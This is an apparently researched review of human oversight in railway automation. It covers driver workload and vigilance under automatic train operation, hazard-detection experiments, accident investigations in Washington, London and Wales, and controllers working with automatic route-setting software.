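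DLR's workload questionnaire runs from 0 to 200, with 100 as the level the driver would consider ideal. Most other workload questionnaires run from low to high, so researchers have to guess how low is too low. Drivers with ATO reported less workload than drivers without it, and the drivers' scores were well below the ideal. Much of the drivers' remaining load came from taking in information, and less came from remembering or deciding. In a companion experiment, signallers' workload was close to ideal.

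Vigilance researchers disagree about whether watching demands too much of people or too little, and Brandenburger and colleagues note that railway researchers had made conflicting predictions on the same point. Their drivers' answers suggest that the problem is too little demand. Only five of the 29 drivers had worked with ETCS before, so the novelty of the equipment probably made the task more interesting than it would be after a year of daily service.

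A rating below the ideal does not by itself show that anyone drove less safely. The inference that they did is reasonable, because Brandenburger and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers with ATO performed worse and reacted more slowly to critical events, but it combines results from different experiments.

Long spells of supervision may also make drivers tired. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, measured fatigue in 26 drivers over two hours of manual and automated driving in a simulator, using bodily signs and the drivers' own reports. Fatigue rose significantly over the session. Because people also tire when they drive by hand, this counts against ATO only if supervising makes fatigue rise faster or further than manual driving does. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, who cite this experiment, argue that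 pure monitoring leads to monotony and fatigue, and that railways must take measures to keep GoA2 drivers able to act quickly.

Seven Dutch drivers also took part in the joint simulation with traffic controllers that Dressler and colleagues report. The drivers' workload stayed fairly stable whether ATO was on or off. This is weak evidence against the German result because the simulator could not produce an emergency, each run was short, and the drivers rated the simulator's realism at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 from the traffic controllers. The drivers also drove each scenario by hand before driving it with ATO, so they already knew what was coming in the ATO run.

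### Where drivers look

A supervising driver has to look at the track to notice a person on it and stop the train. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe eye-tracking research in which drivers using ETCS watched the cab display continuously, with only a few glances at the track. With ETCS, there may be no trackside signals to look for.

PZB, an older German protection system, checks trains only at certain points and leaves the signals at the trackside. According to *When Something Is in the Way*, drivers using PZB also paid less attention to the track and more to the desk than drivers without it, and a study of British drivers with ETCS had similar results.

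Protection and cab signalling thus draw drivers' attention into the cab even when they drive by hand. Many main lines will get ETCS and ATO close together, and a before-and-after comparison on such a line would make ATO appear responsible for a change that ETCS partly caused. The fair comparison is between drivers with ETCS who control the speed themselves and those whose speed ATO controls. ATO could even let drivers look outside more, because they no longer need to follow the speed limit on the screen, or they may keep watching the screen to check on ATO.

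Drivers who look at the track less do not necessarily see hazards later. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, measured how quickly 43 professional drivers noticed objects on or beside the line. The study used two simulators, at DLR and the Technical University of Berlin. Orange or brownish cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres high, appeared 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw one. The drivers drove with PZB, with ETCS and on sight.

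All of them drove by hand, so the experiment says nothing directly about GoA2. It provides a baseline for alert drivers:

- Size mattered most. Drivers often spotted the largest cubes in under two seconds, while the smallest typically took them between 4 and 14.
- Low contrast lengthened reaction times by 25 per cent.
- Driving on sight shortened them by 47 per cent compared with driving under PZB.
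- ETCS made no significant difference compared with PZB, although the routes differed and could have hidden one.

Drivers also took more than twice as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h. That sounds like poor attention at low speed, but it is mostly geometry. A small object 800 metres away is hard to see until the train gets closer, and a slow train takes longer to get closer. The distances make this plain. For the 90-centimetre brownish cube in the Berlin simulator, the typical reaction times work out as follows:

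| Speed and protection | Reaction time | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, PZB | 11.1 s | 120 m | 680 m |
| 100 km/h, PZB | 7.8 s | 220 m | 580 m |
| 100 km/h, ETCS | 6.7 s | 190 m | 610 m |
| 160 km/h, ETCS | 4.8 s | 210 m | 590 m |

Drivers therefore noticed the cube at roughly 600 to 700 metres at any speed. A train that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A driver under PZB who braked on seeing the cube would stop with some 30 metres to spare. If the driver braked two seconds later, as a supervising driver might because of the time needed to take over, the train would hit the cube at about 20 km/h. At 160 km/h the train could not have stopped within 800 metres even without the delay.

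Real drivers would probably be slower than this. The participants knew that cubes would appear, had a clear view along straight track and did not have to decide whether the object was dangerous. They also did not grow sleepier during the session, which lasted about three hours.

The research was meant to help approve driverless trains. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) explains that a certifying authority needs performance targets for the cameras and software that would replace the driver's eyes, and that these targets can legitimately be based on human performance. The same cubes would also be a good way to test GoA2, with half the drivers controlling the speed and the other half watching ATO control it.

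### Trials on real track

The Netherlands has tried ATO on working railways with a driver in the cab. ProRail, which manages the Dutch network, tested it with a freight locomotive in December 2018 and then with a passenger train between Groningen and Buitenpost. ProRail says the second trial gave a first impression of what automatic driving means for drivers. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch rail company NS tests self-driving train; it arrived on schedule* (2019) covered a test by NS, the national passenger operator.

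NS also made a test run at GoA2 on the Hanzelijn, a line east of Amsterdam. In RailTech's *‘Combination of persons and technology important for ATO research’*, the project manager, Luuk Kessels, called the human factor an important theme but said that NS mainly wanted to learn about capacity and energy use. It is sensible to measure those in a short trial, but such a trial is less suited to studying boredom, because a driver using new equipment for the first time, with engineers interested in every stop, is unlikely to be bored. Dressler and colleagues mention that NS has also studied drivers in more realistic simulators, but give no results.

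*D39.2* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports that operators in later European demonstrations generally saw benefits in ATO, such as more consistent and predictable running, but that the demonstrations also exposed problems with workload, trust, procedures and display design.

The most detailed account of how the job would change is a forecast from a task analysis on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, reported by Dressler and colleagues. Researchers listed what drivers do today on a passenger train and used published research to predict how each task would change at GoA2.

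Besides supervising ATO, the driver would still inspect the train before departure, watch the platform, talk to the traffic controller and deal with animals, people or fallen branches on the line. In winter, drivers sometimes get out to clear snow and ice. The driver would also gain some work at GoA2, closing the doors without the attendant, who now helps. Most of the remaining tasks occur before departure or at a platform, so how little the driver has to do would depend on the distance between stations.

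Some parts of a line may be unsuitable for automatic train operation (ATO), so the driver would have to take over on reaching one. If the driver did not, the train would brake automatically. Taking over here is much easier than stopping for a person on the track, because the railway knows the place in advance and the train is safe even if the driver does not respond.

According to the analysis, drivers might confuse automatic with manual mode, as well as suffer boredom, fatigue and fading skill. Some might trust ATO too little to hand over control, while others might trust it too much and be slow to take control back. Drivers now cope with leaves on the rails by accelerating gently and braking early, and they would get less practice at this technique if they rarely braked by hand.

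Dressler and colleagues predicted these risks without measuring them, and they ask for expert workshops or field observations to check whether the risks match real GoA2 operation. The forecast relies on earlier research on drivers, including work by Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, so it isn't independent confirmation of their conclusions.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The main weakness of this research is that its best measurements, which timed reactions to hazards under an autopilot, come from students rather than professional drivers. The German experiments used professional drivers, but the ones with ATO measured workload and fatigue, and the one that timed reactions had no ATO. Experienced drivers might do better than students because they know the line and where trouble usually starts, or worse because they have learned over thousands of journeys that trouble hardly ever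 comes.

Faults were also far too common. The new experiment had roughly twice the fault rate of the earlier one, although Marinakos and colleagues wanted a lower rate. They believed the earlier experiment had included six faults in every 45 minutes, but Lanzilotta and Sheridan's own figures for it come to only about two an hour, counting the stuck cars. Two equipment faults in 45 minutes would mean 20 in a shift of seven and a half hours. If a real driver met one such fault in a month of 20 shifts, the simulated rate would be 400 times too high.

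Frequent faults keep both manual drivers and supervisors alert. Their effect on the difference in alertness between the two groups is harder to predict, but the experiments may understate that difference. Manual drivers must keep looking ahead for signals, gradients and braking points, even if no hazard ever appears. Supervisors have less reason to look ahead, apart from spotting hazards, so their attention should suffer more as hazards become rarer. This argument is weaker with ETCS, because drivers get much of what they need from the screen.

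The sessions were also short, and no participant had come to rely on ATO through long use. Three hours is enough to show a vigilance decrement and perhaps some fatigue, but much too short to show complacency that builds up over months without a failure, or the loss of skills over years.

Drivers on the Victoria line and most of the Paris metro already supervise automatic trains every day, so there are plenty of people to study, but it is hard to know what they miss. A train's recorder can show when a driver braked, but not when a driver failed to see a trespasser who stepped clear in time. Cogan and colleagues make a similar point about accident statistics, which often leave out near misses.

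## What do accidents under automatic operation show, and who is held responsible?

Accident investigators can recover some of what a train's recorder leaves out by interviewing staff, replaying radio calls and working out what a person could see. Four investigations, in Washington, London and Wales, only partly support the idea that supervisors cause accidents by failing to watch. At Notting Hill Gate in London, a driver missed a danger that was visible on the screen in front of him. At Shady Grove, near Washington, the driver noticed the problem at once, but his instructions were to leave the train under automatic control. The other two cases began with signalling faults that the staff on duty had almost no way of seeing.

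### When the rules forbid driving by hand

In November 1995 an unusual number of Washington metro trains had flat patches on their wheels, and managers suspected that drivers were causing them by braking by hand. For most of the system's 20 years, controllers had let drivers switch to manual in bad weather. A rule also limited drivers to 25 mph when entering a station in those conditions. The managers ended manual driving in bad weather, except in emergencies, and sent notice of the change to controllers but not to drivers.

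Seven weeks later it snowed, and trains began sliding past their platforms. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces one train's last ten minutes:

- **10:27 pm.** The driver, who had been in the job for about two months, reported that his train had overrun Twinbrook station by its full length of four cars. The controller told him to carry on in automatic.
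- **10:31.** The train overran the next station, Rockville, by one car. With its front beyond the platform equipment, it lost its 59 mph limit, and the system reset to the highest speed for that stretch, 75 mph (121 km/h).
- **10:35.** The driver reported the 75 mph reading. The controller knew why it had appeared and told him to stay in automatic.
- **10:36.** The driver reported that the train was now actually doing 75 mph.
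- **10:37.** The controller asked whether the speed had dropped, and the driver answered "35/35". Those were probably the speeds the system was permitting, because the train was still doing more than 50 mph, with 1,140 feet to go to the platform at Shady Grove.

The train ran through the station and hit an empty train parked 470 feet beyond the platform. The driver died, but his two passengers were unhurt.

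Neither he nor the controllers knew how poorly the trains could brake on ice. The signalling layout was designed for trains that could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second, but the equipment that stops wheels from sliding was only required to achieve 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails. From 75 mph, a train needs about 2,500 feet to stop at the first rate and about 4,700 feet at the second. This train had 2,822 feet in which to stop at the platform and 3,422 feet before it reached the parked train.

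Closer watching would not have helped here, because the driver read his display correctly and reported it with about two minutes to spare, enough time to stop the train. But he could slow it only by ordering a full stop, against the controller's instruction. The controller later said he had not felt that this was an emergency in which he could "put my job on the line" and order manual driving. His colleague on the same desk said he had asked several times that evening for permission to let drivers go manual, and the superintendent had refused each time.

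The NTSB attributed the probable cause of the accident to the metro's management and board. It found that the controllers were responsible for running trains but lacked the authority and procedures to do so. The ban had also failed to reduce flat wheels, which rose from 82 in the six weeks before it to 92 in the six weeks after.

### Faults that staff could not see

Thirteen years later, the same metro's signalling failed to detect a train near Fort Totten station. A track circuit sends an electrical signal through a section of rail. When a train's wheels divert the signal, the system treats the section as occupied. Faulty equipment near Fort Totten was producing a false signal that looked like the real one, so the system treated the section as empty when a train was in it.

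This had happened to almost every train for five days without a collision. A train inside the section received no speed commands, but most trains were moving fast enough to roll through to the next section. On 22 June 2009 one driver, operating his train manually in a queue of trains, entered the section at about 25 mph and stopped inside it. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the system had already stopped the automatic train behind him. Seventeen seconds after that train stopped, the system cleared it to accelerate to 55 mph (89 km/h). It hit the stationary train less than a minute later.

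A curve and a fence hid the stationary train at first. Investigators repeated the approach with similar trains and found that part of it came into view at 1,180 feet and all of it at 470 feet. They also calculated how fast the moving train would have been going at impact if its driver had braked at various points:

| Emergency braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| At the first partial view | None; stops about 600 feet short |
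| At the full view | 24 mph |
| 3 seconds after the full view | 44 mph |
| When the driver actually braked | About 49 mph |

The first row is inferred from the next two and does not come from the NTSB. Those two rows imply that the train needed a little under 600 feet to stop from 55 mph. The driver could therefore have prevented the collision by making an emergency stop within about seven seconds of the first glimpse.

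Not using those seven seconds does not make her careless. She had told her passengers that there was a train ahead, so seeing part of one would not have surprised her, and it is hard to tell from behind whether a train is stationary or pulling away. The system had stopped her train and then let it proceed, as it did whenever a queue cleared. To use those seven seconds, she would have had to assume that the protection had failed, and a driver who assumed this every time part of a train came into view could not run a rush-hour service. The NTSB cited research on complacency to explain her trust in the system, but concluded that she had too little time once the train was in full view. Rescuers found her dead at the controls, with the emergency brake button pressed.

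The control room had alarms for faulty track circuits, but they went off about 8,000 times a week, or once every 75 seconds, and the display returned to normal without anyone having to acknowledge them. Maintenance staff had the best chance to prevent the crash, days before it happened. After the same kind of fault caused two near-collisions in 2005, the metro devised a test that would have exposed this fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed had heard of it.

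The 2017 failure on the Cambrian line in Wales is a useful test of whether people notice when protection silently disappears, although it was not an accident under automatic driving because drivers there control the speed themselves. The line has no trackside signals, and a computer in the control centre sends the speed limits to the trains' ETCS equipment.

On the night of 19 October the computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year, and failed to reload seven temporary speed restrictions. Signallers had to check a screen before they let trains run again, and the designers relied on this check to bring the system up to the required level of safety. But the same software fed both the computer and the screen. When it failed, the screen went on displaying the old restrictions with green flags beside them, so the signallers' check found nothing wrong. *Loss of safety critical signalling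 data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found one visible clue. The green flags came back all at once, rather than one by one as after a normal restart, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported anything. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver then told the signaller that his display was not showing the restriction, and a technician discovered that no train was receiving any of the speed restrictions. People who defend keeping a driver in the cab sometimes point out that a driver exposed the fault, but he did so only after his train had sped through the restriction.

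Nobody was hurt, but the restriction was there to give people at a level crossing time to get clear. If they could see 200 metres along the track, they would have 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h but only nine seconds at 80 km/h.

The first three drivers could have caught the fault, since they were supposed to know the restrictions from a weekly notice and report any that were missing. RAIB reminded drivers of this duty but made no recommendation about it, reasoning that ETCS is meant to enforce the limits without relying on anyone's memory and that staff naturally come to rely on it. Instead, it recommended that the supplier develop a technical fix. The regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*).

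### A passenger caught in the doors

London's Central line normally runs at GoA2. The driver checks the platform on a screen in the cab, then presses two buttons to start the train. On 31 January 2018 a 78-year-old woman tried to board at Notting Hill Gate as the doors were closing. They shut on her bag, and its handles were twisted round her wrist. A safety circuit stops the train from starting if something is holding the doors apart, but it could detect only objects at least 6 to 8 millimetres thick. The bag was about 3 millimetres thick where the doors closed on it.

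RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station* (2018) reconstructs what happened next. The driver pressed the start buttons at about the moment the doors closed, but the train did not move because the circuit had not yet registered that the doors were shut. His screen then clearly showed the woman. He tried again five seconds later, and by the time the train moved off, people on either side of her may have hidden her from view. About ten seconds after that, he saw what he thought was a coat caught on the train, and he braked. The train had dragged her 75 metres along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel, and she spent a month in hospital.

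Of the four cases, this is the one that a more attentive person would most probably have prevented. On that journey the driver had been pressing start five to seven seconds after the doors closed. He had five camera images to check, and research for main-line railways recommends 10.5 seconds for four images and 12 for six. His stop at Notting Hill Gate was the shortest of the 16 that investigators sampled.

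However, he had five commendations and no disciplinary record, and RAIB ruled out tiredness and phone use. RAIB thought that an undemanding, repetitive job had led him to go through the steps without consciously taking in what was on the screen. A related effect is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because they do not expect it. In experiments on this effect, about a third of trained, experienced people miss the target. The Underground assumed in its risk assessment that two incidents of this kind would happen every three years on the whole network, so most drivers will never see one.

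It is less clear how much ATO contributed to the accident. Drivers who control the speed by hand make the same check at every platform, and passengers have been caught in doors on those lines too. RAIB had investigated three similar Underground incidents, and one did not involve an ATO train. RAIB argued that automation dulled the driver's attention, based on general research and the regularity of his timings, but it had no comparison with manual drivers.

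Quicker reactions may not be enough either. At Archway in 2023, on another line with ATO, the driver noticed a passenger being dragged and braked after about 20 metres, according to RailAdvent's *Report released into London Underground incidents involving passenger drags*. The passenger was still seriously injured. More sensitive doors would help more, since the door circuit on a newer type of Underground train detected an identical bag when RAIB tested it.

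### Hindsight and missing cases

An investigator knows which train was stationary and which passenger had her bag in the door, but the people involved had to pick these out from hundreds of moving trains and passengers who were fine. The clear view at Notting Hill Gate comes from a computer model of one moment on one camera, in which RAIB could label the passenger. The driver had a few seconds to check five small images, and had previously had several false alarms over things like newspapers. It is fair to say that he could have seen her, but much harder to say how many other drivers would have.

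Four accidents also cannot show whether automation makes railways more or less safe, because the collisions that ATP prevents seldom lead to a published investigation. The Notting Hill Gate data include two small examples of the equipment holding a train in a station. Earlier in the same journey, at Chancery Lane, the driver pressed start before the train had permission to leave, and the equipment held it there. At Notting Hill Gate, it held the train again until the doors registered as closed. The first incident had no consequences, and few people would have heard of it without the accident.

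Successful supervision is just as hard to count, because when a driver stops in time, the only result is a delay and perhaps a log entry. The NTSB noted in 1996 that people, rather than the automatic system, had caused most of the Washington metro's accidents up to then. The only earlier fatal accident, in 1982, involved a train under manual control and killed three passengers. A fair comparison of manual and automatic driving would need the number of dangerous situations that arose under each, including those that ended safely, and railways do not generally have that number.

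### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator often takes the blame when a highly automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She thinks public accounts of both put too much emphasis on the operators' errors and too little on the confusing systems they had to work with.

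The official investigations of these railway cases mostly did not follow that pattern. RAIB's policy is not to assign blame, and the NTSB traced both Washington collisions to management, maintenance or equipment. Employers and courts need not reason the same way. In 2016 a passenger getting off a crowded Northern line train at Bank was caught in the doors and dragged a short distance. London Underground's own report blamed the passenger, who was not operating the system, and put the incident down to "customer action" on the grounds that the passenger was late in getting off. When RAIB reviewed the incident, it saw no clear gap between this passenger and the others leaving the train.

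Washington's rulebook shows how an organisation can build a crumple zone without meaning to. It gave drivers "ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety and required them to stop if anyone ordered them to do something unsafe. In 1996 the driver at Shady Grove had that responsibility on paper but had been told to stay in automatic. In 2009 the driver of the stationary train at Fort Totten cited the same responsibility to explain why he was driving by hand, saying he did not trust the automation to stop properly at stations. The NTSB found that he had broken the rules, because the provision was meant for unusual circumstances and he had no evidence of any. Both readings of the rule are defensible, so a driver has to guess in the moment whether investigators will later consider the circumstances unusual enough.

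The European Union Agency for Railways' paper on the changing role of staff advises that action and responsibility should go together. On that principle, the organisation that chooses, maintains and relies on ATO should be responsible for how it drives, and the person in the cab only for what they can perceive and have the power to change. For main lines, the EU's Railway Safety Directive already makes train companies and infrastructure managers responsible for the safe operation of their parts of the system, although individual drivers can still be held liable under national criminal law.

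The cases give little reason to think that a lack of fear of blame contributed to the accidents, though supervisors might watch less carefully if they expected no blame. The drivers in Washington had their own lives at stake, and at Shady Grove a controller was less willing to act because he feared for his job. But Elish's argument does not show that operators are never at fault. The driver at Notting Hill Gate had the means and the authority to make a proper check. It is reasonable to hold him partly responsible for not making it, provided the railway is also held responsible for the design of the doors and the job.

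### What the EU AI Act asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal attempt to define adequate human oversight. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
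- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Washington controllers would not have met the requirement for authority.

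However, Article 14 does not apply directly to trains. The Act lists the EU's railway interoperability directive among the transport laws that keep their own approval procedures, and it exempts AI safety components under those laws from most of its requirements. Article 106 instead amends the railway directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes new technical specifications that concern AI safety components. This duty falls on the Commission and would affect railways only through a revised specification.

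The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date makes Article 14 binding on main-line trains. The list of sensitive uses covers safety components in road traffic management but does not mention rail. The Act is even further from applying to metros, because the interoperability directive excludes them. Most current ATO probably isn't AI under the Act's definition, because it follows rules that engineers wrote, but a camera system that has learned to recognise obstacles would be. The Act may apply to equipment that monitors the driver before it applies to equipment that drives the train, because its list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

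If a future specification copied Article 14, a railway could easily claim that a GoA2 driver met it, because the driver has an emergency brake, training and a view of the line. But the article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and the Act sets no detection rate or reaction time for this. A driver could have all three and still notice only half the hazards in time. To show that oversight was effective, the railway would have to measure how often and how quickly its drivers detect realistic failures.

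Monitoring-only supervision could plausibly pass such a test for hazards that are visible, recognisable and far enough away, provided the driver may act without permission. It could not pass for a fault like the one on the Cambrian line, where the signallers made the check the designers had relied on, but the failure had already corrupted what they were checking.

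## What happens to traffic controllers when routes set themselves?

Machines began setting routes on the London Underground ten years before they began driving trains there. The first began operating at Kennington in 1958 and read the timetable from holes in a roll of plastic, according to Rail Engineer. British Rail followed in 1989 with computers that could also decide which train should go first.

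Traffic controllers who work with automatic route setting have more to do than GoA2 drivers, and their mistakes usually cause short delays rather than deaths. In the main British experiment, automation reduced controllers' workload and improved their results. The danger in their job comes mostly from tasks that are not automated.

### How automatic route setting works

The software holds the day's timetable and receives each train's position from the signalling. As a train approaches a junction, the software looks up where the train should go and checks whether another train needs the same track at about the same time. If one does, the software applies priority rules that take account of how late each train is. It then requests the route from the interlocking, as a controller would.

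Suppose a stopping train is due at a junction at 10:43, and an express due at 10:40 is running five minutes late. If the stopping train goes first, the express loses another six minutes behind it. If the stopping train waits, it loses four. Sending the express first saves two minutes overall, but a controller may know a reason to send the stopping train first, for instance that its driver has to take out another train soon afterwards. Both orders are safe, because the interlocking prevents the two trains from entering the junction together.

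Controllers rarely switch the software off completely, except in extreme disruption. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, explain that controllers usually work alongside it. They can set a route before the software does, or disable the software over one stretch of track. But the software does not show which route it will set next, so controllers have to judge from experience when to step in.

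The software's choices also depend on the information people have entered. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, interviewed controllers who complained of poor programming and planning data, and of poor decisions during disruption.

### When a wrong decision becomes dangerous

Railways have not traditionally treated traffic supervision as safety-critical, since other equipment keeps trains apart. Belmonte, Boulanger and colleagues (2006), in *Role Of Supervision Systems In Railway Safety*, pointed out the exceptions: maintenance teams on the track, trains running without ATP, coupling and uncoupling, and emergencies in which passengers have to leave a train. In these cases only a procedure protects people, and it relies on a controller who knows what is happening.

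A near miss at Heaton Norris, near Stockport, in December 2017 shows how quickly the interlocking's protection can be lost. A broken-down freight train was keeping two signals at red, with a passenger train waiting at each. The controller felt under growing pressure and gave both drivers verbal authority to pass them. This is a normal procedure when a signal will not clear, but the controller must then make the checks the interlocking would have made. The points were still set for an earlier train, so one passenger train would cross into the path of the other. One driver noticed and stopped. The other went through the points at 30 mph and narrowly missed the first train.

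The signal box at Heaton Norris still used levers, so the incident is not evidence against automatic route setting. But the software would not have helped, because it can only send route requests to the interlocking, which would have rejected the request.

Similar incidents happen in modern control rooms. In 2014 a controller at a computer workstation misread signal LR224 as LR244, or the other way round, and let five people start work on a line with a train still approaching. They got clear two or three seconds before it passed at 102 mph.

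Both cases come from RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), which analysed 337 incidents. Of the 333 that RAIB sorted by type of signal box, 178 concerned lines that controllers were supposed to have closed for track workers. Another 64 involved people trapped inside the barriers at level crossings that controllers watched by camera, and 45 involved controllers telling someone by phone that it was safe to cross. Only 31 were irregular train movements like the one at Heaton Norris.

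RAIB found fewer irregular movements at computer workstations than it expected, possibly because many of them have automatic route setting. It could not fully allow for differences between signal boxes, so this is only weak evidence that the software improves safety. The software also reduces safety indirectly, because it lets one controller handle far more trains over a larger area, where more farmers and track workers telephone for permission to be on the line. Simon French, then the chief inspector, said in a statement with the report that it was "asking a lot of signallers to always make the right call".

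Automatic route setting can occasionally create a hazard. Rail Engineer describes a level crossing where the software's designer added a rule to delay the crossing's operation, without realising that the interlocking already delayed it. The combined delay could leave people on the road with less warning of a train.

### Three ways to run the same railway

Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson, human factors researchers who worked with the infrastructure company Network Rail, tested what the software does for controllers in ordinary conditions. They recruited six men from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience. Each man worked the same half-hour of traffic three times on a simulator of an area he knew, and the order of the runs varied. In one run he set every route by hand. In another he could set up fixed automatic routes, which send every train down the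 same path until the controller cancels them. In the third he had full automatic route setting. Halfway through each run, a platform closed at a busy station.

The controllers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. Balfe et al. report these averages:

| | By hand | Fixed automatic routes | Automatic route setting |
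|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Timetable score | 75% | 82% | 85% |

Workload rose most with automatic route setting, by 1.9 points compared with about 1.1 for the other two. The researchers suggest that controllers had to make a mental effort to get back into the work, and they see signs of what others call clumsy automation, which helps when there is little to do and gets in the way when there is a lot. That label seems harsh here, because even after the closure, controllers with automatic route setting reported less workload than controllers working by hand did before it, partly because the software kept setting routes elsewhere in the area.

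The simpler fixed routes provided about 70 per cent of the improvement in the timetable score, and two of the six controllers did better with them than with the full system. The difference between the two kinds of automation was not statistically significant. A railway might reasonably ask whether the more complicated software is worth the extra cost.

The experiment is much less informative about failures. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so nobody can tell whether the advantage lasted through the closure. The researchers chose a platform closure because it needed few telephone calls and no special safety rules. Calls would have made the workload ratings harder to interpret, and the researchers had ethical concerns about a participant misapplying the rules. The choice was sensible for measuring workload, but it left out the verbal permissions and line closures where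 a controller's mistake is most dangerous.

### How controllers watch

To find out what controllers do in real service, Balfe and her colleagues observed 21 of them at eight workstations in four control centres. Each of the 24 observations lasted 90 minutes, from 4:30 to 6 pm, and a researcher recorded the controller's activity every five seconds. On average, controllers spent their time as follows:

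| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Watching, sitting back | 27% |
| Watching, sitting up | 21% |
| Nothing to do with signalling | 22% |
| Looking up timetables and delays | 11% |
| Setting routes or otherwise stepping in | 9% |
| Talking to drivers, colleagues and others | 8% |

The researchers called the upright posture active monitoring and the relaxed one passive monitoring. Controllers tended to monitor actively between interventions, when they expected to have to decide something, and passively during quiet periods. Posture is a crude guide to attention, and when some controllers leaned back with their hands behind their heads, the observer could not tell whether they were looking at the screens. But controllers often stepped in straight after a passive spell, so they must have been taking in at least some of what was happening.

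Balfe and colleagues suggest that switching between active and passive monitoring is a good way to save effort without losing track of the traffic. This is plausible, and the work they observed was very different from Mackworth's clock test. A passive spell lasted 27 seconds on average, and no controller left the desk for as long as three minutes. A GoA2 driver cannot break up the monitoring in this way between stations. However, the observations took place in the late afternoon, when a controller has plenty of trains to deal with. A quiet night shift might be more like a vigilance experiment.

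In the half-hour experiment, controllers sat back for about six minutes in every 15 with automatic route setting, compared with 22 seconds when they set routes by hand. The researchers had no validated way to measure situation awareness in signalling, so they did not measure it and could not show whether the relaxed controllers knew less about their trains.

### Trust, understanding and steering the software

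Controllers at the same workstation, at the same time of day, behaved very differently. Across the observations, controllers spent 1 to 19 per cent of their time on interventions and 4 to 66 per cent away from signalling work. One controller chose not to use the software.

Balfe and colleagues gave the controllers a questionnaire of 19 statements about the software and compared those who had intervened most with those who had intervened least. The controllers who had intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software, understood how it worked and knew why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most for trust, but the researchers concluded that understanding may matter more with real safety-critical systems.

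The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. All the controllers agreed that the software performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it coped well with disruption. Because they gave the same answers, those answers cannot explain why some controllers intervened more than others, so the software's competence may still matter a great deal. Each group had only five to eight people. Comparing nineteen statements across three kinds of activity required 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, which is more than chance would normally produce but not enough to be sure of any one result.

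It is also unclear which group did the better job, because the study did not measure delays. Someone who understands the software may be right to leave it alone, or may do so too often.

Balfe's thesis draws on earlier research to set out principles for good automation. Besides being reliable and competent, automation should be visible and understandable, and people should be able to direct it. The principles also cover robustness, accountability, error resistance and the loss of skills. Her main criticisms of automatic route setting were that it gave controllers too little information and poor ways to direct it.

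Controllers have found their own way to steer the software, using reminders. A reminder is a marker placed on a signal on the screen to prevent anyone from setting a route there, usually to protect people or equipment on the track. Because reminders also block the software, controllers use them to stop it from sending a train the wrong way. In the experiment, they spent about seven times as long placing reminders with automatic route setting as when they set routes by hand, although the closed platform needed the same protection in both cases. This works, but a colleague who takes over the desk may have to find out which reminders protect somebody and which only hold back the software.

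### When automatic trains make work for the control room

The British software took over part of the controllers' job. Automating the driver's job can instead give controllers more to do, as the joint Dutch simulation of GoA2 showed. Julia Lo of ProRail and researchers from the University of Twente reported the results in March 2026, in the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*. Thirteen traffic controllers, six network controllers and seven drivers took part over seven days. Each day's team ran the busy line through Schiphol Airport, with the controllers in one room and the driver in another.

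In the morning the team worked with trains as they run today, and in the afternoon every train had ATO. Both halves of the day included the same two scenarios. In one, trains entered the area six, seven and ten minutes late and delayed others. In the other, a police operation held a train at Schiphol while a set of points failed elsewhere. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale:

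| | Trains as today | Trains with ATO |
|---|---|---|
| Late trains: traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Late trains: network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption: traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption: network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase in workload was statistically significant for the late trains but not for the disruption. None of the average ratings was above the middle of the scale, so the controllers were probably not overloaded. Average trust in automation across all participants fell from 3.5 before the first session to 3.2 after the last, on a five-point scale.

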